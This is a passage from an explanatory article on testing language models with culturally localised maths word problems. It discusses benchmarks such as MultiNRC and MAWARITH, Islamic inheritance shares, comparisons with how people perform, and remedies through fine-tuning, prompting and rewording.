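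Flawed rewrites can't explain everything in the English results, however. In each country, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed between 18 and 28 rewrites after solving the originals. Claude should fail any rewrite whose reference answer is plainly wrong, so there can hardly be more than about 30 of those per country, and some of Claude's failures must be due to chance. Mistral Large solved nearly as many originals but failed between 49 and 75 of their rewrites. Its remaining failures need another explanation, such as surface matching, or ambiguous and badly spaced text that a better model reads as intended.

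Surface matching is hard to reconcile with a different set of results. It predicts that any change of wording should lower accuracy, yet new names did not do so in most of the African languages or in the Arabic tests of Gemma, while new currencies did. It would fit better if models had memorised the English originals but not the translations, but then accuracy should fall mainly in English, and the currency loss in Arabic would need a separate cause.

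Retesting repaired problems could help distinguish the two explanations. A team could have local readers blindly recheck the problems that several models failed only after the rewrite, repair any faults, and run the problems again alongside control rewrites with American details. If the models now solve the repaired problems, the rewriting caused the errors. If they still fail and also fail the controls, that suggests surface matching. The test would show that the local culture itself makes a problem harder only if models fail the repaired version but solve the control.

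## New settings and practices, beyond swapped words

A localised problem can avoid every fault described so far and still describe an American situation. In Karim and colleagues' rewrites, a Moldovan called Aleksandr mows the lawn and a hostess in Suriname hands out party gift bags. The rewrites keep the original sentence order, the numbers and the phrases that signal each operation. A model that solved the original problems by matching surface features can still rely on nearly all of those features.

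Swapping words can expose only a very fragile solver. The scenario hardly changes, so a model that passes has shown little about whether it can solve problems in new settings. To learn more, testers can replace the whole story and keep the equations, or introduce a local practice that changes the equations too.

### A new story on the same equations

In a new-story test, a local writer receives the equations and numbers behind a problem, but not its text, and invents a story that fits them and has the same answer. The problem about Lisa and Peter's chocolate bars, for instance, reduces to (3.5 + 4.5) × *x* = 64, so *x* is 8. A writer in Mombasa might describe a *matatu*, a shared minibus, that makes three and a half round trips before lunch and four and a half after it, burning 64 litres of diesel in the day, and ask how much it burns on each round trip. The half trips make sense because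 the driver can eat at the far end of the route. Apart from the numbers, the new problem keeps almost none of the text that a model may have memorised.

This test has a weakness, because two stories can differ in much more than culture. The new one may be longer or clumsier, or may give the numbers in a less convenient order. As with swapped words, the test therefore needs a control. American writers invent new stories from the same equations, under the same limits on length and irrelevant detail, and the tester compares the local stories with those. Several writers should work on each equation, so that one person's awkward style isn't mistaken for a cultural effect. The test also needs more problems than a word swap does, since two separate stories will produce more discordant pairs than two versions of one story.

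None of the studies of localised GSM8K problems did this. *Macaron* (2026) comes closer, though it isn't a test of word problems. People filled fixed templates with content from different countries, and each item exists in English and in a local language. Its 11,862 items are multiple-choice or true-or-false, which makes lucky guesses more likely.

### A practice that changes the answer

In a practice-dependent problem, a local custom or law enters the calculation, so the answer must change. For example, a man dies without debts or a will and leaves an estate of 240. His only heirs are his wife, a son and a daughter.

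| Heir | Equal division | Usual Sunni shares |
|---|---|---|
| Wife | 80 | 30 |
| Son | 80 | 140 |
| Daughter | 80 | 70 |

The Sunni shares come from the fourth chapter of the Qur'an. If a husband left children, verse 12 gives his widow one eighth, which is 30 here. Verse 11 gives a son twice as much as a daughter, so the children divide the remaining 210 into 140 and 70.

With swapped words, a model that simply remembers the old answer gets full marks. Here the old answer is wrong.

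However, the text has to make clear which rule applies. If the family in the story splits the money equally, the answer is 80 each in both Lahore and Ohio. If the man's mother is alive, she takes a sixth, or 40, and the children have only 170 to share. A writer who knows the practice well may leave out such details because they seem obvious.

Many other practices affect arithmetic in smaller ways:

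| Practice | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million) | Five plots of land at 12 lakh rupees each | 60 lakh, which Indians write 60,00,000 |
| Nominal age in China | A baby born a week before Lunar New Year | One year old at birth, two a week later |
| Lunar calendar | A birthday kept at the Mid-Autumn Festival | 1 October in 2020, 6 October in 2025 |
| Prices that include tax | A shirt marked 110 where the tax is 10% | The buyer pays 110, not 121, and 10 of it is tax |
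| Lending without interest | 10,000 borrowed for two years | 10,000 to repay, not 11,000 as at 5% simple interest |

Rewrites that introduce a new practice sometimes need care. An Islamic bank may avoid interest by buying a car for 10,000 and selling it to the customer for 11,000 in instalments. This practice is quite different from an ordinary loan, but the customer pays the same amount as with a loan, so the problem no longer tests whether a model knows the practice.

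### Problems written by native speakers

Fabbri, Mares and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing models, built *MultiNRC* (Multilingual Native Reasoning Challenge) by asking native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese to write questions from scratch. The benchmark has 1,055 questions in four categories: language rules, wordplay, traditions and "math reasoning with cultural relevance". Each of the 261 maths questions requires at least one step that depends on something local, such as a calendar, a currency or a way of counting, so plain arithmetic in a local setting didn't qualify.

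One of the French problems, about a house sold *en viager*, could not be made by changing the names in an American mortgage problem. The buyer pays €90,000 at once and then €500 a month until the elderly owner, who goes on living there, dies. The house is worth €150,000 in 2025 and gains 1% a year, and the owner was born in the year of the sixth Cannes film festival. The solver must find how old she will be when the purchase becomes a bad deal. The sixth festival was in 1953, so she is 72 when she sells. After 13 years the buyer has paid €168,000 for a house worth about €170,700, and after 14 years €174,000 for one worth about €172,400, so the answer is 86.

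When the benchmark was released in July 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro had the best overall score, at 49.0%. Maths was the hardest of the four categories, with an average score of 23.3% across 14 models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in maths, solving 107 of the 261 problems (41%).

The scores are low by design, because the writers tried each question on five leading models and kept it only if at least three failed. The five models' average on those attempts therefore can't have been above 40%. Scores on questions selected this way help compare models, but they don't measure how often a model fails on an ordinary French or Mexican problem.

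Eight models have since passed o3-pro's score on Scale AI's *MultiNRC* leaderboard, and the top three score 65.2%, 64.7% and 62.3%. The leaderboard gives no separate scores for maths. The questions and answers have been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training. Scale AI's more recent overview, which includes models from autumn 2026, doesn't list the benchmark, so the strongest current models may have no published score.

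Natively written problems still need checking. In one Spanish example, a seller in Tijuana offers a fridge for 20 *milagritos* (slang for 20,000 pesos), including value-added tax. The buyer pays an amount equal to that tax every month for 12 months, then gets back the tax on the total paid. The reference answer is 16,355.56 pesos, which fits a tax rate of 8%, the reduced rate near the US border, instead of Mexico's usual 16%. At 8%, the price includes 1,481.48 pesos of tax, and the 12 payments total 17,777.78 pesos.

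The reference answer then subtracts 8% of that total. But if the total includes tax, as the original price did, the tax is only 1,316.87 pesos and the answer is 16,460.91. A model that knew the border rate and treated both prices as including tax would be marked wrong, although two layers of native reviewers had approved the problem.

### Why the English versions were easier

Native speakers also translated the maths questions into English, keeping the local practice in each. This should separate the difficulty of the practice from the difficulty of the language. The table shows some of the results, including the change in accuracy when the question was in English.

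| Model | French | Change in English | Spanish | Change in English | Chinese | Change in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 57.1% | −5.2 | 24.5% | +17.9 | 24.4% | +12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.7% | +2.6 | 41.5% | +0.9 | 43.6% | +10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 32.5% | +3.9 | 21.7% | +18.9 | 32.1% | +15.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.0% | +2.6 | 18.9% | +17.9 | 14.1% | +9.0 |
| Average of 14 models | 29.8% | +1.0 | 18.7% | +19.1 | 23.3% | +12.5 |

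Fabbri and colleagues think that models recall the relevant local facts more reliably in English. This is supported by one of their examples, in which someone leaves home with four green banknotes and a silver coin with a golden rim, and comes back with €200. In English, o3 identified four €100 notes and a €1 coin, and correctly answered that €201 was missing. In French, it subtracted correctly but mistook the coin for €2 and answered €202. This is only one problem, though, and overall o3 did worse on the French maths problems when they were posed in English.

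The selection of questions also favours the English versions, because the writers kept questions that models had failed in the original wording, and nobody filtered the English wording in the same way. But the questions about traditions went through the same filter, and their scores changed by only −5.0, +3.5 and +1.4 points for the three languages, so selection alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 19 points.

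A third possibility is that the translations are easier to understand. The translators had instructions to carry over the logic of a question rather than its literal words. The fridge problem is full of Mexican slang, and a plain English version would be easier for the model to interpret. If many of the Spanish questions are like that, part of the gain is unrelated to maths or local practices.

The team also told the models to reason in English about the original questions. This did not change the French and Spanish maths scores on average and added 1.8 points to the Chinese ones. The instruction may have changed very little about how the models reasoned. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, read the working of several models and found that they nearly always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the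 question.

### Inheritance cases

Islamic inheritance suits this kind of test because its rules are strict and a program can check the result. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) traces software for calculating basic shares back to at least 2016. More recently, the QIAS 2025 shared task tested language models on multiple-choice questions in Arabic. AlDahoul (2025), in *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases*, used a majority vote of o3 and two Gemini models, which scored up to 92.7% and placed third.

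A model can choose the right option without applying the rules correctly. *MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires models to work out the whole case. It contains 12,500 Arabic cases, 500 of them for testing, with shares from an online inheritance calculator and explanations from experts. A model has to decide which relatives inherit, since closer ones can exclude more distant ones, and then assign their shares. If the fixed shares add up to more than the estate, it must reduce them all in proportion (*awl*). If they leave a surplus that nobody is entitled to, it must redistribute it (*radd*).

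| Model | Overall score (out of 1) | Cases with the right heirs (of 500) | Score for shares in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 390 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.39 | 108 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 74 | 0.61 |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 0.37 | 64 | 0.73 |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 0.33 | 44 | 0.54 |

Qwen3-32B scored highest of the open-weight models, with 0.44 overall. When the weaker models made mistakes with heirs, they mostly listed people who shouldn't have been included, such as the dead man's brothers when he had a son. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fairly cheap model in 2025, so today's leading models can probably solve most of these cases.

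Each model had only 4,096 tokens for the question and its working, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length. The marking can raise scores, because it accepts any share within 0.1 of the correct one. In the estate of 240, the daughter's correct share is 70/240, or 0.29. A model that divided the estate equally would give her 0.33, which would be marked correct.

### Missing knowledge or failed reasoning

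A model that answers "80 each" may have no idea that Sunni law has its own shares, or may know them and fail to apply them. A tester can distinguish these by giving the same problem with increasing amounts of help:

- **Setting only.** The family is Sunni and lives in Lahore, and the question is what each heir receives by law.
- **Practice named.** The prompt adds that Sunni inheritance rules apply.
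- **Rule stated.** The prompt adds that a widow with children receives one eighth and that a son receives twice a daughter's share of the rest.

If naming the practice is enough for the model to solve the problem, it had learned the rule but hadn't applied it to the story. If only the full rule helps, the model either hadn't learned it or couldn't retrieve it. A model that fails even with the full rule has trouble with the reasoning, the arithmetic or the text. Another useful test is to set the problem in an invented country with invented shares, such as one ninth for the widow and three times as much for a son. The model can't recall the answer from training, so success shows that it can follow an unfamiliar rule.

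The closest published comparison to this is between the two Fanar models from Qatar. Fanar-Sadiq, the version specialised in Islamic subjects, looks up the relevant rules in reference works before it answers. It made 741 mistakes with heirs, compared with 1,105 for the general version. It wrongly included far fewer relatives (456 against 937) but wrongly excluded more (285 against 168). Looking up the rules seems to help, but the model still has to apply them, and its overall score was only slightly higher. The two versions may also differ in other ways, so a test with one model and two prompts would be better evidence.

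Knowledge and reasoning can be hard to separate in a legal system. Bouchekif and colleagues describe a case in which the dead person's parents inherit everything, because the father excludes four half-sisters. The sisters still reduce the mother's share from a third to a sixth. Some models correctly named the parents as the only heirs but gave the mother a third, quoting the verse that grants it, although the same verse contains the exception. These models had evidently learned part of the rule, and a prompt with the full verse would show whether they could apply the rest.

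Skorobogat and colleagues sorted by hand the errors that a large reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 made in 11 languages. On competition maths translated from English, most of the errors were faulty reasoning, including all of those in French, Russian and Thai. On INCLUDE, a set of multiple-choice questions from local sources, most were wrong facts (over 96% in Bengali and Chinese). This is to be expected, since INCLUDE is meant to test regional knowledge, but it illustrates a risk for maths tests built from local material, which can easily end up testing factual knowledge instead of reasoning.

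A wine problem in MultiNRC comes close to that. The solver has to convert a grape harvest from cubic *codos de ribera* (an old Spanish unit), subtract the wine that fits into 11 casks, and work out how many 1.5-litre jugs will hold the rest. The answer is 13. Gemini answered 15 and o3 answered 9,872, both because they had the wrong value for the unit. Gemini was nearly right. The casks hold about 7,100 litres and under 20 litres are left over, so an error of about 0.05% in the volume is enough to add two jugs. Stating the length of a *codo* in the prompt would make this a fair test of reasoning.

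### How people do

People who can reason often do worse on problems with unfamiliar stories, so a similar drop in a model's accuracy isn't a sign that it can't reason. In the research that Suchdev and Lovato review, picturing an unfamiliar situation leaves pupils less working memory for the maths. Pupils may also feel that the problem was written for somebody else, and a sense of not belonging can lower their motivation and results.

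*Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (1985), a well-known Brazilian study, shows how much the situation can affect performance. Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann bought goods from five young street vendors in Recife and noted how they worked out the prices. They later gave the same children similar sums in a formal test. The children were right 98% of the time at the stall, 74% on word problems and 37% on sums with no context. One twelve-year-old correctly charged 140 cruzeiros for four coconuts at 35 each, but got 200 when multiplying 35 by 4 on paper. The written error doesn't show that the child couldn't work out the price of four coconuts.

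Adults also miss a familiar structure in a new setting. In experiments from the early 1980s, Gick and Holyoak asked students how to destroy a tumour with rays that would damage healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is to aim several weak rays at it from different directions. About one student in ten found this unaided, and about three in ten found it after reading about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. When told that the story might help, about three quarters found it. Many students could therefore apply the idea but hadn't noticed that it was relevant. Naming the practice in a prompt is meant to show whether a model that fails has the same problem.

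These comparisons have limits. Only five vendors took part, and they worked aloud at the stall but mostly on paper in the test, so familiarity wasn't the only difference. The tumour problem depends on a sudden insight, unlike a GSM8K problem. Some of the models' losses are also harder to excuse by comparison with people. An adult who has trouble with a *viager* contract can still reason well, but would probably not start making mistakes because Lisa had become Momna Janjua, and most of the published accuracy gaps come from changes of that kind.

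None of the localisation studies measured how well people solve the same pairs of problems. A useful experiment would give the American and Pakistani versions to pupils in both Chicago and Karachi, with each pupil seeing only one version of any problem. If each group did better on its own country's version, researchers could compare the models' losses with the size of that advantage. If the pupils in Karachi also did worse on the Pakistani version, the rewrites would be the most likely cause.

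## Reducing the loss

If a gap remains after a team has repaired its rewrites and run control rewrites, the model is probably the cause. A developer can try to reduce the gap by training the model further, while a user can only change the prompt or reword the problem. Researchers have tried training and prompting on localised problems, with mixed results. Rewording takes the least effort, but hardly anyone has tested it.

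### Training on localised problems

Azime and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which means that they trained them further on examples of the task. They prepared four sets of examples from the GSM8K training problems:

- machine translations into African languages and French
- English problems with local names and money
- translations that their pipeline had localised
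- a combination of all three

They trained each model on samples of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples from each set, and on the full 25,100. They then calculated

accuracy on localised problems − accuracy on plain translations

This is the accuracy gap with its sign reversed, so a positive figure means that the model did better on the localised problems.

The score can improve while the model gets worse. Suppose a model solves 30% of the translations and 27% of the localised problems, for a score of −3. If training lowers these to 25% and 26%, the score rises to +1, although the model solves fewer problems of both kinds. Azime and colleagues give neither the accuracy of the fine-tuned models nor the difference before training, so readers can't tell whether this happened. A higher score also isn't always better, because a model that ignored names and currencies would score about zero.

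They conclude that training on localised data makes models significantly more robust, and that the combined data work best. In their main table, the combined data give positive scores in nearly every language. But that table uses a different training size for each language and model because, they say, languages need different amounts of data. The appendix has the results for every size. The table below shows how many of the 17 languages had a positive score after training on the combined data.

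| Model | Sizes chosen for the main table | 1,000 examples | 25,100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 10 | 7 |

With the full training set, the average score is slightly negative for both models (−0.4 and −0.2). For Amharic, the main table lists LLaMA's score as +0.93, from training on 1,000 examples, but with 10,000 examples it is −1.07. The table doesn't always use the size with the highest score, since Gemma scored +3.60 in Kinyarwanda with 1,000 examples and the table lists +0.67. But choosing sizes after seeing the results makes a positive score more likely even if the training has no effect.

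Most of these scores are also too small to mean much. Only three of the 136 in the main table reach two points in either direction. The test has 250 problems, apparently asked with three prompts each, so one of LLaMA's two Amharic scores amounts to seven more correct answers out of 750, and the other to eight fewer. If 5% of outcomes differed between the two versions, chance alone could easily move a score by 1.6 points, and by more if a model tends to give the same answer under all three prompts.

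Some of the scores may be copying errors. LLaMA's scores for the combined data are identical at 10,000 and 25,100 examples in all 17 languages, which two separately trained models would be very unlikely to produce. In the main table, Gemma's four scores for Hausa are the same as its four for Amharic, and its four for Kinyarwanda are the same as its four for Sotho.

Azime and colleagues suggest that Kinyarwanda gained more than other languages because only about 150 of its 1,500 training problems had nothing to localise. That is plausible, but a random sample of 1,000 examples across 18 languages would contain only about 55 in Kinyarwanda. With the full set, LLaMA's score in Kinyarwanda fell from +1.73 to −0.27, although more localised examples should have helped.

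Localised training data may still be useful, but this experiment can't show it. A better experiment would fix the training set size in advance, repeat each training run several times, and report accuracy on both the original and localised problems before and after training. It would also train a copy of the model on control rewrites, since any extra training on word problems might help. The names in the test problems should not appear in the training data, but in this experiment both sets of names seem to come from the same lists.

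### Step-by-step prompts and worked examples

Prompting is easier to test, and it can greatly affect accuracy. The next table compares two zero-shot prompts used by Tomar and colleagues, a plain one and one that asks the model to think step by step. The figures are averages over the five regions.

| Model | Localised problems solved, plain prompt | Localised problems solved, step by step | Gap, plain prompt | Gap, step by step |
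|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 57.1% | 68.9% | 16.9 | 5.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1-70B | 53.4% | 87.2% | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 71.5% | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.8% | 88.8% | 9.5 | −2.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 61.3% | 66.7% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 51.3% | 91.1% | 0.5 | 2.9 |

All six models solved more of the localised problems with the step-by-step prompt, but the gap grew for three of them. Judged by the gap alone, the plain prompt would be the better choice for LLaMA 3.1-70B, but with that prompt the model failed nearly half the problems in every version. Many of those failures probably come from answers in the wrong format, so the step-by-step prompt may have improved the models' reasoning less than their scores.

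The most encouraging result was for LLaMA 3.1-8B, whose gap shrank by 11 points while its score on the original problems hardly changed. A single worked example reduced the gap slightly further, to 4.3 points. A poor prompt can therefore account for most of a small model's apparent cultural gap, and fixing the prompt takes almost no effort.

Worked examples can reduce the loss, but they don't always help. Xu and colleagues gave the open model GPT-OSS 20B eight worked examples in the language of the problem. On problems with new names and an irrelevant sentence, its average accuracy over nine languages rose from 58.6% to 63.9%, but on the original problems it rose by only 0.8 points. New names alone had lowered its accuracy by just 0.2 points, so the examples probably helped it ignore the irrelevant sentence. Xu and colleagues ran the full comparison only on this model because the others often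 did worse with examples than without.

They also tested whether a model should write its working in English or in the language of the problem. On problems with new numbers, working in English raised DeepSeek V3's average from 72.8% to 74.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 71.8% to 72.7%. DeepSeek gained more than three points in Swahili, Igbo and Yoruba. This is an easy remedy for language difficulties, though a pupil who can't read English would need the explanation translated.

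### Models that reason at length

Reasoning at length before answering might reduce the loss without any special prompt, but no published study seems to have tested this on pairs of original and localised problems.

The closest evidence comes from Enevoldsen and colleagues, who ran several models on their localised templates with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy, with larger gains for smaller models and for languages with less text online. The gain was also slightly larger for languages whose grammar is very different from English, but this difference disappeared in some versions of the analysis. The dataset doesn't include an unlocalised version in each language, so the results can't show whether reasoning makes models less sensitive to local names or money.

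Switching to a newer model may be the simplest remedy for some losses. In Xu and colleagues' test, changing the numbers lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 12.7 points on average, but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's by only 4.4, even with its reasoning at the lowest setting. The newer model did no better with new names, which lowered its score by 1.2 points and the older model's by 0.7, but both of these losses were small.

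Better reasoning also can't make up for not knowing a custom. *x1* (2026) compares two small reasoning models released by DeepSeek. The one built on Qwen beat the one built on LLaMA by about 20 points on MGSM, but trailed it by almost 19 on each of two tests of cultural knowledge. Someone choosing a model for inheritance problems should therefore check its knowledge of inheritance law as well as its maths score.

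### Rewording the problem

A user who can't retrain the model can make the problem clearer. Anyone testing this has to make the same change to the original and the control rewrite, as with any other repair.

Currency is a good place to start, because changing it lowered accuracy more than changing names or places in the Arabic tests. "HTG .1" could become "0.10 Haitian gourdes", with a zero before the decimal point and the currency written out after the number. If the problem uses smaller units, it should state how many make up the larger one. Nobody has tested whether these changes help. They would probably fix misread decimals but may not do much for the Arabic loss, because the currency is already a word after the number in the example that Abo Mokh and colleagues print. The loss varied by country, from 0.6 points with Jordanian dinars to 2.5 with Egyptian pounds, so a tester could begin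 by reading the Egyptian errors.

**Unfamiliar words.** Explaining a word in brackets can reduce the loss as well as help find its cause, though nobody has tested this on localised problems. The explanation should give only the word's meaning. For *gorgor*, "a bird of prey" is fair, but "a bird with two legs" gives away a fact that the original problem expected the solver to know.

Users can prompt the model to list the quantities and how they are related before solving the problem. For Camari's debt, the list would be a loan of 100, interest of 2% a month and a term of three months. The model can then solve the problem from the list, without the names or the shillings.

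Nobody has tried such a prompt on localised problems, but *AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) trained models to do something similar. A program or a second model replaces the numbers in the problem with symbols. The trained model writes a solution in symbols, and software puts the numbers back and calculates the answer. Training starts with example solutions, then uses reinforcement learning to reward equations that give the right answer and equations close to those in the reference solution.

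They tested this on GSM-Symbolic problems with new English names and numbers, against the untrained models with eight worked examples. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, improved from 34.0% to 44.6%. The much stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 87.7% to 90.2%, but its score on the 100 originals dropped from 95% to 91%. Its gap therefore shrank from 7.3 points to 0.8, and more than half of that came from doing worse on the originals. (Gao and colleagues suggest that the training may undo some overfitting to familiar problems, which is possible, but four problems are weak evidence.)

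Training barely changed the stronger model's score on problems that were reworded but kept the same numbers, which are closer to localised problems (90.5% before and 89.9% after). The method seems to help mainly with new numbers and distracting details. Training on the example solutions alone left this model at 78.5% on the problems with new names and numbers, well below its score before training. Gao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models were poor at imitating abstract solutions from examples in a prompt, so an instruction to list the quantities may help less than training.

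Some problems need a fact that only the user has, such as the number of travellers in the Solomon Islands getaway. *QuestBench* (2025) uses a simpler case, in which Janet had some eggs, ate one, and wants to know how many are left. A useful assistant would ask how many she had to begin with.

Models seldom ask for missing information. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) reports that large reasoning models usually tried to solve incomplete maths problems anyway, and asked only about half the time even when the prompt explicitly encouraged it. When they did ask, it was mostly about the right thing. These problems weren't localised, but leaving out a traveller is much the same as leaving out the number of eggs.

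An ordinary accuracy test would mark a model wrong for replying with a clarifying question. *MIRA-Math* (2026) avoids this by giving the missing facts to a second model, which supplies one when the solver requests it. A localisation test could do the same, giving the second model the fact that two people are travelling. A simpler option is to accept an answer with a stated assumption, such as "10,400 if only he travels, 15,400 if you go too".

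If the ambiguity comes from the wording, whoever wrote the problem should fix it. Enevoldsen and colleagues found an ambiguous dice problem about how much more likely one result is than another, when the chances are a half and a quarter. The answer could be twice as likely or 25 percentage points more likely, so they added the words "expressed as percentage points".

### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Remedy to try first | Has anyone tested it? |
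|---|---|---|
| Many answers are missing, cut off or have no working | Ask for steps, give one worked example and allow longer answers | Steps and examples, yes: accuracy often rises a lot, but the gap may not shrink |
| Accuracy falls just as much on control rewrites | Look for memorised text or harder numbers, and try a newer model | Partly: newer models and training on symbols help with new numbers |
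| Most of the loss is on problems about money | Write amounts and currencies out in full | No |
| The model misunderstands a local word | Explain the word in brackets | No |
| The model solves the English version but fails the translation | Ask for the working in English | Yes: gains of about one to three points |
| The model succeeds once the prompt states the local rule | Put the rule in the prompt, or let the model look it up | Only indirectly, on inheritance cases |
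| Different answers rest on different assumptions | Add the missing fact, or have the model ask for it | Asking, yes, but not on localised problems: models often fail to ask |
| The loss persists after all this, and the team can train the model | Fine-tune on localised problems, and compare with training on control rewrites | Fine-tuning, yes, with no reliable gain so far; the comparison, no |
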